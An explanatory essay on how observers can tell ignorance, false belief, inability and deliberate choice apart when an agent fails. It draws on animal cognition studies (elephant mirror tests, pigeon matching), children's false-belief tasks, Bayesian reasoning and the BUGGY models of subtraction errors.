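# What failure reveals about an agent's mind: telling ignorance, false belief and choice apart from behaviour

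## What can explain an agent's failure?

People explain what someone does by attributing beliefs, desires and abilities to her. This is hardest when she does not get what she seems to be after, because different states of mind can produce the same failure.

Suppose a woman puts a toy into one of two boxes. Later someone else moves the toy to the other box and locks both. An observer who does not know whether she saw the move watches her tug at the first box, which is empty. The scene comes from experiments such as the one in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017), where the observers were apes.

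Several things could explain why she is tugging at that box. She may have no idea where the toy is and be trying a lid at random. She may believe that the toy is still where she left it. She may know that it is in the other box but want this one open for another reason, perhaps to put something else in it. She may know where the toy is but be unable to work the lock, and be practising on the nearer box because it has the same one. She may have planned badly, deciding to go through the boxes in order without noticing that she has time for only one. Or she may have meant to reach for the other box and reached for this one out of habit.

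Several of these explanations can be true at once, so finding one does not rule out the others. The woman has failed both to get the toy and to open the box. A false belief would explain why she is at the wrong box, and her trouble with the lock would explain why the lid stays shut.

### Belief, desire and goal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a belief as the attitude someone has when she takes something to be the case. She need not be thinking about it at the time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is the way she believes it to be and false otherwise, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way she wants it. If the woman believes that the toy is in the first box, she has a false belief and an unsatisfied desire. She can correct the belief by changing her mind,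 but the desire will stay unsatisfied until the world changes.

The nature of desire is more disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. People don't always act on this disposition. Someone who craves a mango may not go shopping for one, because she is asleep or wants to stay at home even more. A goal is narrower than a desire because it is a state of affairs that the agent is actually acting to bring about.

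This definition of desire refers to belief, and what a belief leads someone to do depends in turn on her desires. A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and does not want to get wet. So acting as though something were true is decent evidence of believing it, but only if the observer makes assumptions about the person's other beliefs and desires. Many pairs of belief and desire could explain a single tug at one box, and whether an observer could ever tell from behaviour which pair is right is a separate problem.

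The philosopher Dennis Stampe also gives a counterexample to the action-based theory. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, that is, miss both her serves and lose the point. Nerves then lead her to serve that way. On the definition above, she seems to have wanted the double fault, which is absurd. Some theorists respond by defining desires as states whose *function* is to produce action, and a belief about double-faulting does not have the function of causing a double fault. However the theory should be repaired, the case shows that an agent can foresee a failure, and even bring it about by foreseeing it, without having chosen it.

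### Ignorance and false belief

In ordinary speech, someone who is wrong about where the toy is "does not know" where it is, and many philosophers would agree. The standard view takes ignorance to be the absence of knowledge. The philosopher Rik Peels argues instead that it is the absence of *true belief*, a view set out in *Ignorance*, a review of his 2023 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Both views count a false belief as a kind of ignorance, but only the standard view also counts a lucky guess that the guesser sincerely believes.

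That usage is reasonable for asking whether ignorance excuses a wrong, but for interpreting behaviour it treats as one two states that lead people to act differently. Here, ignorance means having no belief, or no settled belief, on a matter that bears on the goal. A false belief is a definite belief about such a matter that is wrong. A woman who last saw the toy in somebody else's hands is ignorant of where it is now, while a woman who saw it go into the first box and didn't see it moved has a false belief.

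Peels's own list shows that even the narrower category is mixed. Apart from disbelieving a truth, he distinguishes

- suspending judgement on a question,
- not having made up one's mind,
- never having considered a matter that one would accept at once on thinking of it,
- never having considered a matter on which one would need more evidence,
- lacking the concepts or abilities to consider it at all.

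Someone who has suspended judgement about the toy has an obvious reason to look for it, but someone equally ignorant who has never thought of the question has no such reason and will not search.

### Ability, competence and performance

An ability is a power that relates an agent to an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses another tennis player to distinguish general from specific ability. A trained player has the specific ability to serve when she is on court with a racquet and ball in hand, but only the general ability when she is miles from any court without a racquet. The woman at the box may be good with locks in general and still be unable to open this one, if it needs a key that is elsewhere.

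On the best-known analysis, an agent has the ability to do whatever she would do if she tried. This analysis has drawn a fair amount of criticism, but it explains why observers care so much about whether an agent is trying. Failure is some evidence of inability if the agent tried, but very little evidence either way if she never did. Knowing how to do something is also different from being able to do it. On a common intuition, a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope may still know how to ski and be able to teach it.

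In a *chosen failure*, the agent knew how to reach an outcome and could have reached it, but didn't because she preferred something else. She may have had no interest in the toy, or she may have wanted it a little, but less than she wanted the first box open.

Competence is the knowledge or capacity an agent has, whether or not it shows on a given occasion. Performance is what she does on that occasion, which also depends on her attention, memory, body and motivation, and on how the task is set up. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous, and *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* illustrates it with the extreme case of someone who cannot read a page because her view of it is blocked, but who still has the capacity to read. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machine-learning systems whose errors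 look strange to people. Such an error may reflect missing knowledge, or only a superficial limit on performance.

### Slips, bad plans and deliberate departures

*Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* summarises the psychologist James Reason's classification of human error. Slips and lapses are failures in carrying out or remembering a plan that would have worked. Mistakes arise earlier, in choosing the objective or the means, and both ignorance and false belief can cause them. The British workplace-safety regulator HSE adds violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule or procedure.

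An error's outward form rarely shows what kind of error it is. *Reducing number entry errors* gives the example of a stray decimal point at the end of a number. The computer receives the same wrong number whatever the reason for it. The person at the keyboard may have hit the key by accident (a slip), thought it harmless to end a number with a full stop (a mistake), or wanted to hide something in the accounts (a violation).

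What happens before and after the error is more helpful. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who leaves home without her keys. If she turns back after one step, an observer will probably take the step as a slip, but if she reaches the bus stop, a faulty plan is more likely. Even so, people are not especially good at naming the kind of mistake they have seen. In the study, participants asked about the last sequences they had watched noticed that something had gone wrong in 81% of the flawed sequences in a maze game and 70% in a word-building game, but identified mistaken actions accurately only 20% of the time.

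### Failure presupposes a goal

This all assumes that the woman wanted the toy. If she wanted the first box open instead, then not getting the toy was not a failure. An observer who guesses the wrong goal may see a failure where there was none, and explain it by crediting her with a false belief she never had. An outcome counts as a failure only relative to a goal that someone attributes to the agent, and that attribution can be wrong.

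An observer can also make the opposite error and miss a real failure. In the maze game of Alanqary and colleagues, an agent tries to collect a red gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its only key on the first door without collecting the others, and is then stuck at the second. Human observers took the red gem to be the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. A computer model built on the assumption that agents plan thoroughly and err only in single moves did worse. Because the model could not represent bad planning, it lowered the probability of the red gem when the first door opened and raised that of a yellow one, the only gem still reachable without a key.

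Judging what an agent wanted involves judging how badly she might have gone wrong in pursuing it, so an observer cannot settle the goal first and diagnose the failure afterwards.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations separate more clearly in what the woman does next. The predictions below are defaults, and each has ordinary exceptions.

| Explanation | What usually follows | When it does not |
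|---|---|---|
| She does not know where the toy is | She looks around, asks, or tries boxes in no fixed order | The question has not occurred to her, or searching is too much trouble |
| She believes it is in the first box | She goes straight there, keeps at it, and shows surprise when it turns out empty | Her belief is shaky, so she checks elsewhere early |
| She knows where it is and wants the first box open | The empty box does not surprise her; she fetches the toy once it is worth her while | The reward is too small, or she has a reason to hide what she knows |
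| She cannot work the lock | She goes on trying, changes her grip, asks for help; a reward brings more effort and no success | She knows that she cannot do it, and gives up or never starts |
| She planned badly | She follows the plan for several steps, then backtracks or gets stuck | The detour is so short that it looks like a slip |
| She slipped | She corrects herself almost at once | She does not notice |

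Incentives help considerably in telling these explanations apart. If the woman was busy with the first box by choice, she will walk over to the second when offered money for the toy. If she has a false belief, she will pull harder at the wrong lid. The test is imperfect because money also makes people pay attention. An ignorant woman may start searching in earnest and a careless one may stop making mistakes, and both will then succeed just as the woman who chose the first box does.

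Effort is a similarly unreliable sign. Persistent trying suggests that an agent wants something but cannot get it, yet people who have learned that they cannot do something tend to stop trying, and then look unwilling. Self-correction can mislead too. *Reducing number entry errors* points out that skilled users pay less attention to routine outcomes, so an expert's slip may go uncorrected for longer than a beginner's.

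### Weighing one explanation against another

Since every prediction has exceptions, an observation usually shifts the balance between explanations and seldom settles it. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the shift. For two explanations A and B and an observation E, its odds form is

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = ( P(E given A) / P(E given B) ) × ( P(A) / P(B) )

The last fraction is the prior odds, which is how much more probable A was than B before the observation. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if A is right, divided by how probable it is if B is right. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the observation. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the observation is.

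The tug at the box is about equally likely under false belief and choice, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1. A woman who believes the toy is in the box will tug at the lid, and so will a woman who wants that box open for its own sake. Whether she saw the toy move helps distinguish the two explanations by changing their prior odds. If she was out of the room when it moved, a false belief was likely before she touched anything.

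The same tug is modest evidence for false belief over ignorance. A woman who believes the toy is in the first box goes there almost every time, while one who has no idea where it is, and nothing else to draw her to either box, goes there half the time. The tug is therefore about twice as likely under false belief. With twenty boxes it would be about twenty times as likely, because a guesser would pick that particular wrong box only one time in twenty. So a specific error is better evidence of false belief than failure alone, especially when there are many ways of going wrong.

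The rule compares only the explanations the observer has thought of. A ratio of 20 for false belief over ignorance does not show whether the woman wanted the toy at all. The ratios also depend on the observer's assumptions, such as that a guesser has no favourite box, or that a person who wants a toy will go and get it.

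## When does failing a task show that understanding is missing?

Failing a task shows a lack of understanding only if an agent that understood would have succeeded. Suppose an elephant cannot reach some fruit and does not pick up a stick lying nearby. It may not understand what sticks are for. But even if it did, it would have failed if it did not want the fruit, did not notice the stick, or had a body unsuited to holding it.

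### Competence and performance

The argument took its standard form in linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) argued that performance would directly reflect competence only in an imaginary speaker who had unlimited memory and never got distracted or made a slip. People who know their language still often make false starts and change course mid-sentence, so a linguist can't count each of these as a gap in the speaker's knowledge.

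Most people get lost in the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", one of Chomsky's examples. Nobody has trouble with "the boy who the students recognized", and the longer phrase only uses the same construction twice, one inside the other. Chomsky argues that no particular rule of grammar could exclude such phrases, and attributes the difficulty to things like limited memory. With pencil and paper, a reader can work out that the students recognised a boy and the boy pointed out a man. She learns no grammar by writing the phrase down, so she must already have known the grammar she needed.

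Performance is still relevant to judging what someone understands. Chomsky says that a linguist has to work out what speakers know from what they actually say, and so does a child learning the language. The distinction between competence and performance means that failing a task does not logically entail a lack of understanding, but it leaves open how much evidence the failure provides.

### How much one failure is worth

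Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a person has or lacks some piece of understanding. People who lack it fail a certain test 95% of the time. The test is an awkward one, and people who have the understanding fail it 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the understanding is missing after one failure is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

The failure has raised the observer's confidence only from 50% to 61%. If people who understand failed only 10% of the time, that confidence would rise to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. People without the understanding fail 95% of the time on both tests, so the difference comes entirely from how often people with it fail, which researchers often haven't measured.

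In the mark test, a researcher puts a mark on a part of the subject's body that the subject can see only in a mirror, usually the face. A subject who looks in the mirror and then touches the mark seems to recognise itself. According to *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, only two of 82 Kenyan children aged between 18 and 72 months passed the test or showed any orientation towards the mark. None of the children had psychological problems, and the likely reasons are culture and a lack of experience with mirrors. Suppose all 82 could recognise themselves. Then about 98% of those with the ability failed, so a failure under the same conditions could raise the probability that the ability is missing from 50% to at most 51%.

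Repeating a weak test may add little evidence, because failures by the same individual on the same test are rarely independent. If five failures on the awkward test were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 10, and the probability that the understanding is missing would rise to 91%. But suppose that whatever caused the first failure persists, so that anyone who fails once will fail all five times. Five failures are then exactly as likely as one, with or without the understanding, and the probability stays at 61%.

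### Elephants and mirrors

In 1989 the psychologist Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants had failed the mark test. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, suspected that the elephants failed because the mirror was fairly small and out of reach of their trunks. The researchers thought an animal might have to explore a mirror's surface before it could learn what the reflection was.

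Researchers at the Bronx Zoo gave three adult female elephants a mirror 244 centimetres square, strong enough for them to handle. The elephants spent between 19% and 50% of the observed time near it, compared with at most 3.3% when it was covered. They brought food to the mirror and ate in front of it, and one of them, Maxine, used her trunk to pull her ear towards the glass. The researchers then painted a visible cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible one on the other, so that any smell or feel of the paint would draw the trunk to both sides. One elephant, Happy, touched the visible mark or the skin close to it 12 times and never went near the invisible one. Maxine and the third elephant touched neither mark.

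If Happy recognised herself, then at least one elephant can do so. But this doesn't show that the first two elephants failed because of their mirror. Plotnik and colleagues changed the mirror's size and distance together, used different elephants, and tested none of them with the old set-up. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* reports that the elephants in the earlier study also used a mirror to find food, so they could get information from a mirror without recognising themselves in it.

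Happy's success did not last either. On her second marking day she stayed away from the mirror, and on her third she stood in front of it but touched neither cross. When the researchers repeated the procedure two months later, none of the three elephants touched a mark. Specialists still disagree about how to interpret these results. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) lists Asian elephants among the species with positive evidence, while *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* treats only the results for chimpanzees, and to a lesser degree orangutans, as undisputed.

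### Sticks and a plastic cube

In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) first placed fruit beyond the bars of an indoor enclosure and gave three elephants bamboo sticks. None of the elephants ever reached for the fruit with a stick. They could hold the sticks, since they scratched themselves and pried at the doors with them.

The researchers then hung fruit overhead in an outdoor yard and provided sticks and something to stand on, which for Kandula, a seven-year-old male, was a large plastic cube. For six sessions he sniffed and stretched towards the fruit. He moved the cube in two of them, but never towards the food. In the seventh session he got the fruit from a branch that hung within reach, but could not pull the whole branch down. He walked off, came back a minute later, rolled the cube underneath, stepped up with his front feet and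 took the branch. The next day he used the cube nine times, to get fruit that was out of reach and to look inside an object fixed to a tree. When the researchers replaced the cube with a tractor tyre, he stood on the tyre to get the fruit in three sessions out of four.

Foerder and colleagues blame the earlier failures on the sticks. An elephant finds food by smelling and feeling with the tip of its trunk, and the tip curls backwards when the trunk holds a stick. An elephant reaching with a stick therefore loses its sense of where the food is, whereas a cube brings its trunk closer to the food. This explanation is plausible and fits the fact that elephants mostly use tools for skin care and rarely to get food.

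The trunk can't explain every failure, though. Kandula had the cube from the first session but didn't use it for six sessions. The two females had an aluminium tub that keepers had trained them to stand on. They had also been trained to push large objects, but neither moved the tub in 28 sessions. One of them, Kandula's mother Shanthi, had moved objects and stood on them to reach things several times in her adolescence. So the longest run of failures in the study includes failures by an animal that had previously done what the task required.

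### Children and false beliefs

Developmental psychologists have had the same argument about young children. In the standard false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and his mother moves it while he is out. The child being tested, who has followed the story, has to say where Maxi will look for the chocolate. Most children from about the age of four name the cupboard, while most three-year-olds name the place where the chocolate is now.

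Three-year-olds do worse than chance, so they are not just losing track of the story and guessing. They may think people look for things where those things actually are. Or they may understand that Maxi is wrong but be unable to hold back their own knowledge of where the chocolate is when they answer.

Peipei Setoh, Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon tested the second explanation in 2016 with children aged two and a half. In their story, someone takes the object to a place the child doesn't know, so the child doesn't have to resist naming its true location. Earlier studies that reduced this demand had often raised young children's performance only to chance. Setoh and colleagues suspected that producing an answer was also difficult, so they first gave the children two rounds of practice at answering the same kind of question. With both changes, the children did better than chance. They failed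 when the practice was less helpful, and when they had the same practice but knew where the object had gone.

This result is good evidence for the view that task demands hide what young children understand, because the researchers named the obstacles beforehand and performance fell when they put either of them back. But a child who has merely noticed that people look for things where they put them could pass without any idea of belief. Older evidence also counts against the view. In 2001 Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined 178 studies of false-belief tasks. Several simplifications raised scores, but they helped older children as well as younger ones, and across task versions and countries children still went from below chance to above it as they grew. If task demands were the only thing holding the youngest children back, removing them should have closed most of the gap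 between younger and older children. Failing the standard task at three is therefore weak evidence that a child has no grasp of false belief, though something does seem to change at around four, and it may well be more than the ability to cope with the test.

### An excuse for every failure

Blaming failure on performance can rescue any claim about understanding, so people should be suspicious of it. Plotnik and colleagues suggest that elephants lose interest in a mark once they realise it doesn't matter, and that a spot of paint may not bother an animal that covers itself in dust and mud. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they would have explained a failure by Happy just as well. It is therefore hard to see what result from these three elephants could have counted against self-recognition.

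The psychologist Euan Macphail took this reasoning to its limit in 1985, when he proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. Whenever one species failed where another succeeded, the cause might be some *contextual variable*, a feature of the test such as how hungry the animal was or how well it could see the display. Most of the published replies were negative, according to Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*. But as Macphail pointed out, nobody has a complete list of the contextual variables that might matter, so nobody can rule them all out. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* concedes that it may never be possible to disprove his hypothesis. The same objection applies to Firestone's argument about machines and to attempts to excuse adults' errors in reasoning.

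An identical task may suit one species' body better than another's, but adapting the task to each species can also make comparisons unreliable. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* observes that small changes can alter how an animal interprets the task, so researchers may be comparing performances on two different tests.

### Testing the excuse

An excuse for failure can be tested if it names a particular obstacle. Whoever offers the excuse should remove that obstacle, leave the rest of the test unchanged, and predict that the subject will now succeed. The new test must still be one that a subject without the understanding would usually fail, since otherwise passing it would not show that the understanding is there.

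The best example in the animal literature is probably the pigeon research reviewed in Colombo and Scarf's *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020). A pigeon sees a sample, say a circle, and then has to peck whichever of two shapes matches it. Pigeons learn to do this, but in early studies they mostly failed to carry the skill over to new shapes and colours. It looked as though they had memorised the displays and had no general idea of sameness.

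One group of researchers then varied how many times a bird had to peck the sample before the two choices appeared. Birds that had to peck it once or not at all failed with new stimuli, while those that had to peck it 10 or 20 times did as well, or nearly as well, as they had with the old ones. The extra pecks apparently made the pigeons treat the sample as a separate thing to be matched. A second group required 20 pecks and was surprised to see its birds fail. They noticed that they had trained their birds with two stimuli, whereas the earlier team had used three. Two stimuli produce only four displays, which a pigeon can memorise, while three produce twelve. Another group of birds, trained with three stimuli, transferred very well to new stimuli.

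The pigeon evidence is much stronger than the elephant evidence because the researchers compared groups that differed in the supposed obstacle and found that performance varied with it. Researchers could similarly test the claim that elephants don't care about paint by putting a mark where an elephant can see it without a mirror. If elephants investigate that mark but ignore the one on their heads, indifference to paint is the wrong explanation.

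A fixed set of methodological criteria also makes it easier to judge whether a failure reflects a poor test rather than missing understanding. Murray, Anderson and Gallup (2022), in *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, drew up 15 such criteria and scored every published gorilla study separately for its methods and its outcome. Readers can then check whether the failures cluster in the studies with weaker methods.

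### When a null result counts

When a study doesn't find the effect it was looking for, how much that null result counts depends first on statistical power, the probability that the study would have found the effect if it existed. Some chimpanzees undoubtedly recognise themselves, but *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* reports that of 92 chimpanzees, 21 explored their own bodies at a mirror and nine of those passed the mark test. If elephants passed at the same overall rate of about 10%, two elephants would both fail 81% of the time. A study would need 30 elephants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one pass.

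Small samples can mislead in the other direction too. Two of five magpies passed a mark test, but none of eight passed in a later study. If 40% of magpies could pass, all eight would fail less than 2% of the time, so that figure was probably too high. With a pass rate of 20%, all eight would fail about 17% of the time, so the second study doesn't rule that rate out. In *Wild recognition*, Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025) criticise most mirror studies for using very small samples and leaving out a control condition. Their own study ran 135 tests on 51 wild baboons, using the spot from a laser pointer as the mark.

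Control tasks can rule out explanations for a failure one at a time. If an animal fails a task but passes a version with the same apparatus, reward and movements that doesn't require the understanding in question, none of those three was the obstacle. It also helps to use methods that don't share an obstacle. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, had elephants pick up a stick tied to the mat they were standing on and pass it to an experimenter. They could pass it only after stepping off the mat, and they stepped off more often than in control conditions where they didn't need to. Knowing that one's body is in the way is not the same as recognising oneself in a mirror, but if elephants had failed this task as well, difficulty with mirrors could not have explained the failure.

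Even a thorough null result may support only a modest conclusion. In *The ‘Shoulds’ and ‘Coulds’ of Meaningful Failures*, Washburn and Whitham (2018) trained five rhesus monkeys for 11 months to reproduce sequences of colours, tones and positions. The monkeys had already done well on many other tasks with the same joystick, including tests of memory. Even after the researchers made the task easier and the rewards bigger, no monkey scored above the 25% it could get by always choosing the same colour or position. Yet three out of five monkeys in an earlier study had learned such sequences, after 10,000 training trials each, so the failure does not show that rhesus monkeys cannot learn them. Washburn and Whitham call a failure meaningful when there is good reason to think it is real and not caused by bad training or a flawed test. They accept that a failure can be meaningful in this sense before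 anyone knows how to interpret it.

### Does success tell more than failure?

On the awkward test described earlier, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. People with the understanding pass 40% of the time, and people without it pass 5% of the time. Starting from a 50% probability that the understanding is present, one pass raises that probability to 89%, whereas one failure raises the probability that it is absent to only 61%.

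A pass is stronger evidence about understanding than a failure only if people who lack the understanding rarely pass, and a shortcut can let many of them pass. Suppose half the people taking an easy test have the understanding. Of these, 90% pass, but so do 70% of the others, because some trick works nearly as well. A pass then raises the probability of understanding from 50% to only 56%, while a failure raises the probability that it is missing from 50% to 75%.

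Washburn and Whitham give a clear case of success by shortcut. They trained four rhesus monkeys to copy a horizontal or vertical line by steering a cursor from one dot to another in a grid of four. The monkeys reached at least 80% correct on both lines, where chance was 33%. When the researchers introduced diagonal lines, the monkeys copied them correctly on only 6 of 32 trials, where guessing would have produced about 11. Training had involved just eight combinations of line and starting dot, and the monkeys had apparently learned which dot was rewarded in each, rather than how to copy a line.

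A transfer test of this kind removes a shortcut, as Chomsky's pencil removes an obstacle, but interpreting the result still takes judgement. Colombo and Scarf imagine an animal that needs 500 trials to learn a matching task and 50 to learn it again with new stimuli. Most researchers would credit it with a general concept, but they would be less sure if it needed 100 the second time.

Povinelli has since come to think that no experiment of the current kind can show that an animal reasons about unobservable things such as weight or belief. In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, Povinelli (2020) argues that any animal able to do so must also represent things it can perceive, such as shapes, postures and facial expressions. Those perceptual representations are enough to explain its behaviour in the tests, so the tests give no reason to think it also reasons about unobservable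 things. More controls won't help, because an animal can respond only to something it perceives.

Povinelli can always explain a success by a perceptual rule, just as Macphail could always explain a failure by another obstacle. Both are right that alternative explanations never run out, but those alternatives need not stay equally probable. An explanation becomes less believable if it needs a new assumption after every experiment. Povinelli would answer that his needs none, since perceptual categories are already broad enough to cover the supposedly new cases. That claim has to be argued experiment by experiment.

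### Whose performance sets the standard?

What counts as failure also depends on how much a researcher demands before crediting an agent with an ability. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner argues that sceptics about animal minds demand too much. He calls their mistake *anthropofabulation*, which combines defining a mental ability by its human version with an exaggerated view of what humans usually do.

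His main example is theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Chimpanzees respond fairly well to what others can see when competing for food, but largely fail to do so when they have to cooperate. Some researchers count success in competition as a limited theory of mind. Sceptics such as Povinelli require an animal to reason explicitly about mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli accepts that people rarely reason this way in everyday encounters, so by that standard much of ordinary human social life would also fail to show theory of mind.

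Comparisons between chimpanzees and humans are often unequal. Buckner cites a review by the primatologist Christophe Boesch, who found that experiments typically compare captive chimpanzees with free-living humans. The chimpanzees face an experimenter of another species, while the children face one of their own, often with a parent nearby. Each difference could make chimpanzees that do understand fail more often, which would make their failures weaker evidence that understanding is missing.

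Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who held that an explanation of any mental operation common to people and animals should apply to both. Researchers should therefore use criteria that they can apply fairly to both. Animals may still fall short, because Buckner allows for criteria that ordinary humans usually meet and animals don't. A sceptic may say that the rare, demanding kind of reasoning is the interesting kind, because it may explain language and culture. Buckner agrees that it deserves study but sees no reason to call it the only genuine form of the ability.

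The Kenyan children are a useful check on the mark test for the same reason. Nobody concludes from their results that 80 of them could not recognise themselves, because much other evidence shows what children of that age can do. We have far less evidence about elephants, so the same uninformative failure is easily mistaken for proof that they cannot recognise themselves.

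## How is ignorance told from false belief?

When a failure does show that understanding is missing, an observer still has to find out whether the agent is ignorant or has a false belief. Teachers care about the difference because a pupil who has never met an idea needs a lesson on it, while one who already believes something else may keep that belief after the same lesson. According to *Multiple Choice Concept Tests*, physics students arrive with stable common-sense beliefs about how the world works, and traditional teaching does little to change them.

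The main clue is the pattern of errors. An ignorant person makes scattered errors or looks for information before answering, while someone with a false belief gives the same wrong answer in every task that depends on that belief. Studies of infants and apes use this contrast when they include an ignorance control.

### Five wrong answers

Some tests are written to make this clue visible. Eedi's *What do 4 million students' responses tell us about mathematical understanding?* describes 12,000 multiple-choice questions. The company matched each of their 36,000 wrong options to a misconception. In one subtraction question, a pupil who always takes the smaller number from the larger chooses A, one who mistakes the minus sign for a plus chooses C, and one who forgets to change the tens digit after borrowing chooses D.

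A pupil who chooses A once may simply have guessed. Suppose she has answered five such questions wrongly and chose the smaller-from-larger option every time. If she was guessing among the three wrong options, the probability of this is

(1/3)^5 ≈ 0.004

Suppose that a pupil with the misconception follows it 90% of the time and otherwise picks another wrong option. The probability is then

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

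The likelihood ratio is about 143. Even if only one pupil in 20 has the misconception, five such answers raise the probability that this pupil has it from 5% to about 88%.

The ratio falls quickly if some of the wrong answers land elsewhere.

| Wrong answers on the misconception's option | Probability if guessing | Probability if following the misconception | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.004 | 0.59 | 143 |
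| 4 of 5 | 0.041 | 0.33 | 8 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.16 | 0.073 | 0.44 |

Three out of five may look like a tendency, but it slightly favours guessing.

The calculation considers only where the wrong answers fell. It ignores the fact that she got all five wrong, which is also some evidence against guessing, since a guesser with four options would get at least one right about 76% of the time. (A score below chance can also be a sign of deliberate failure.)

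The weakest assumption is that a guesser finds the wrong options equally attractive. Test writers try to make wrong options tempting, and one may look right even to somebody with no view. If 60% of guessers' wrong answers fell on the misconception's option, five wrong answers in a row on that option would have a probability of 0.078, and the likelihood ratio would drop from 143 to under 8. The result also depends on when the observer picks the hypothesis. If each wrong option fits some misconception, and the observer waits to see which one the pupil favours, a guesser has three ways to look consistent, and the probability that she does rises to about 0.012.

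### Faulty procedures in subtraction

A pupil who writes out her own answer can go wrong in far more ways, so a match with a particular error is much less likely to be luck. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton used this in BUGGY, a computer model of children's arithmetic that they published in 1978. The model breaks a skill such as subtraction into small procedures, like finding the difference in one column or borrowing from the next. It also stores faulty versions of these procedures, which Brown and Burton called *bugs*. When a faulty procedure replaces the correct one, the program calculates the answers that a pupil with that bug would write.

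VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, describes a bug called Borrow-Across-Zero. To borrow from a column with a zero at the top, a pupil should take one from the column beyond and change the zero to a nine. A pupil with this bug takes the one but leaves the zero as it is. She works out 305 − 117 like this:

1. In the units column, 5 is less than 7, so she borrows. She passes over the zero, changes the 3 to a 2, and writes 15 − 7 = 8.
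2. In the tens column, the zero is still a zero, so she has to borrow again. The 2 becomes a 1, and she writes 10 − 1 = 9.
3. In the hundreds column, 1 − 1 leaves nothing to write.

She answers 98 instead of the correct 188. She would get 315 − 117 right, because it does not require borrowing from a zero.

Other bugs give different answers to the same problem. The last column shows how often each bug turned up on its own in the 1,147 tests that VanLehn's team collected.

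| What the pupil does | Answer to 305 − 117 | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 212 | 103 |
| Adds ten to the units, but takes nothing away when the next digit is a zero | 198 | 34 |
| Borrows across the zero without changing it | 98 | 13 |

VanLehn points out that if we know only that a pupil has not mastered borrowing across zeros, we can predict which problems she will get wrong but not what she will answer. If we can identify her bug, the specific faulty procedure she follows, we can also predict the digits she will write.

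Errors can also look random because nobody has thought of the rule that produces them. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose teacher spent much of the school year thinking that his arithmetic was erratic. The researchers thought so too at first. When a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. For 2975 + 1828, he wrote 3191. Working from right to left, he added 5 + 8 to get 13 and wrote 1, added 7 + 2 and wrote 9, added 9 + 8 to get 17 and wrote 1, and added 2 + 1 and wrote 3. The sum came from a word problem, and the teacher, who saw only the final answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

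Scattered errors are weaker evidence of ignorance than repeated errors are of false belief, because an observer who has looked for a rule behind the errors and found none may have missed one.

An observer can also settle on the wrong rule. Brown and colleagues turned BUGGY into a game in which teachers set sums for a simulated pupil and try to identify its bug. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13 and then tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79. The teachers decided that whenever a column came to more than nine, the pupil added the two digits of the result together. That rule predicts 51 for 21 + 39, but the simulated pupil answered 15. Adding up every digit in the sum gives 15, and it gives the same answers as the teachers' rule for the three earlier sums. The likelihood ratio between the two rules was therefore 1 for those sums, and more of the same kind would not have helped the teachers, who needed a sum for which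 the rules gave different answers.

### How many pupils have a bug?

VanLehn ran all 1,147 tests through DEBUGGY, a program that searches a library of bugs for a set that reproduces a pupil's answers. It found bugs in 375 tests, about a third. Another 351 contained no errors or only slips. The program could not diagnose the remaining 421, mainly because the pupils had made too many slips. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) gives a higher failure rate for such programs, roughly half the children analysed.

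Some of the undiagnosed errors did follow rules. VanLehn had built a model of how pupils learn subtraction, and it produced many faulty procedures that were missing from the library. After he added 44 more bugs to the library to cover these, DEBUGGY found six of the new bugs in the pupils' tests, which three analysts had already gone through by hand. This is good evidence for the method, because the model had produced those six before anyone noticed them in a child's work. But the model accounted for only 25 of the 76 bugs that DEBUGGY found, and it produced 24 that no pupil showed.

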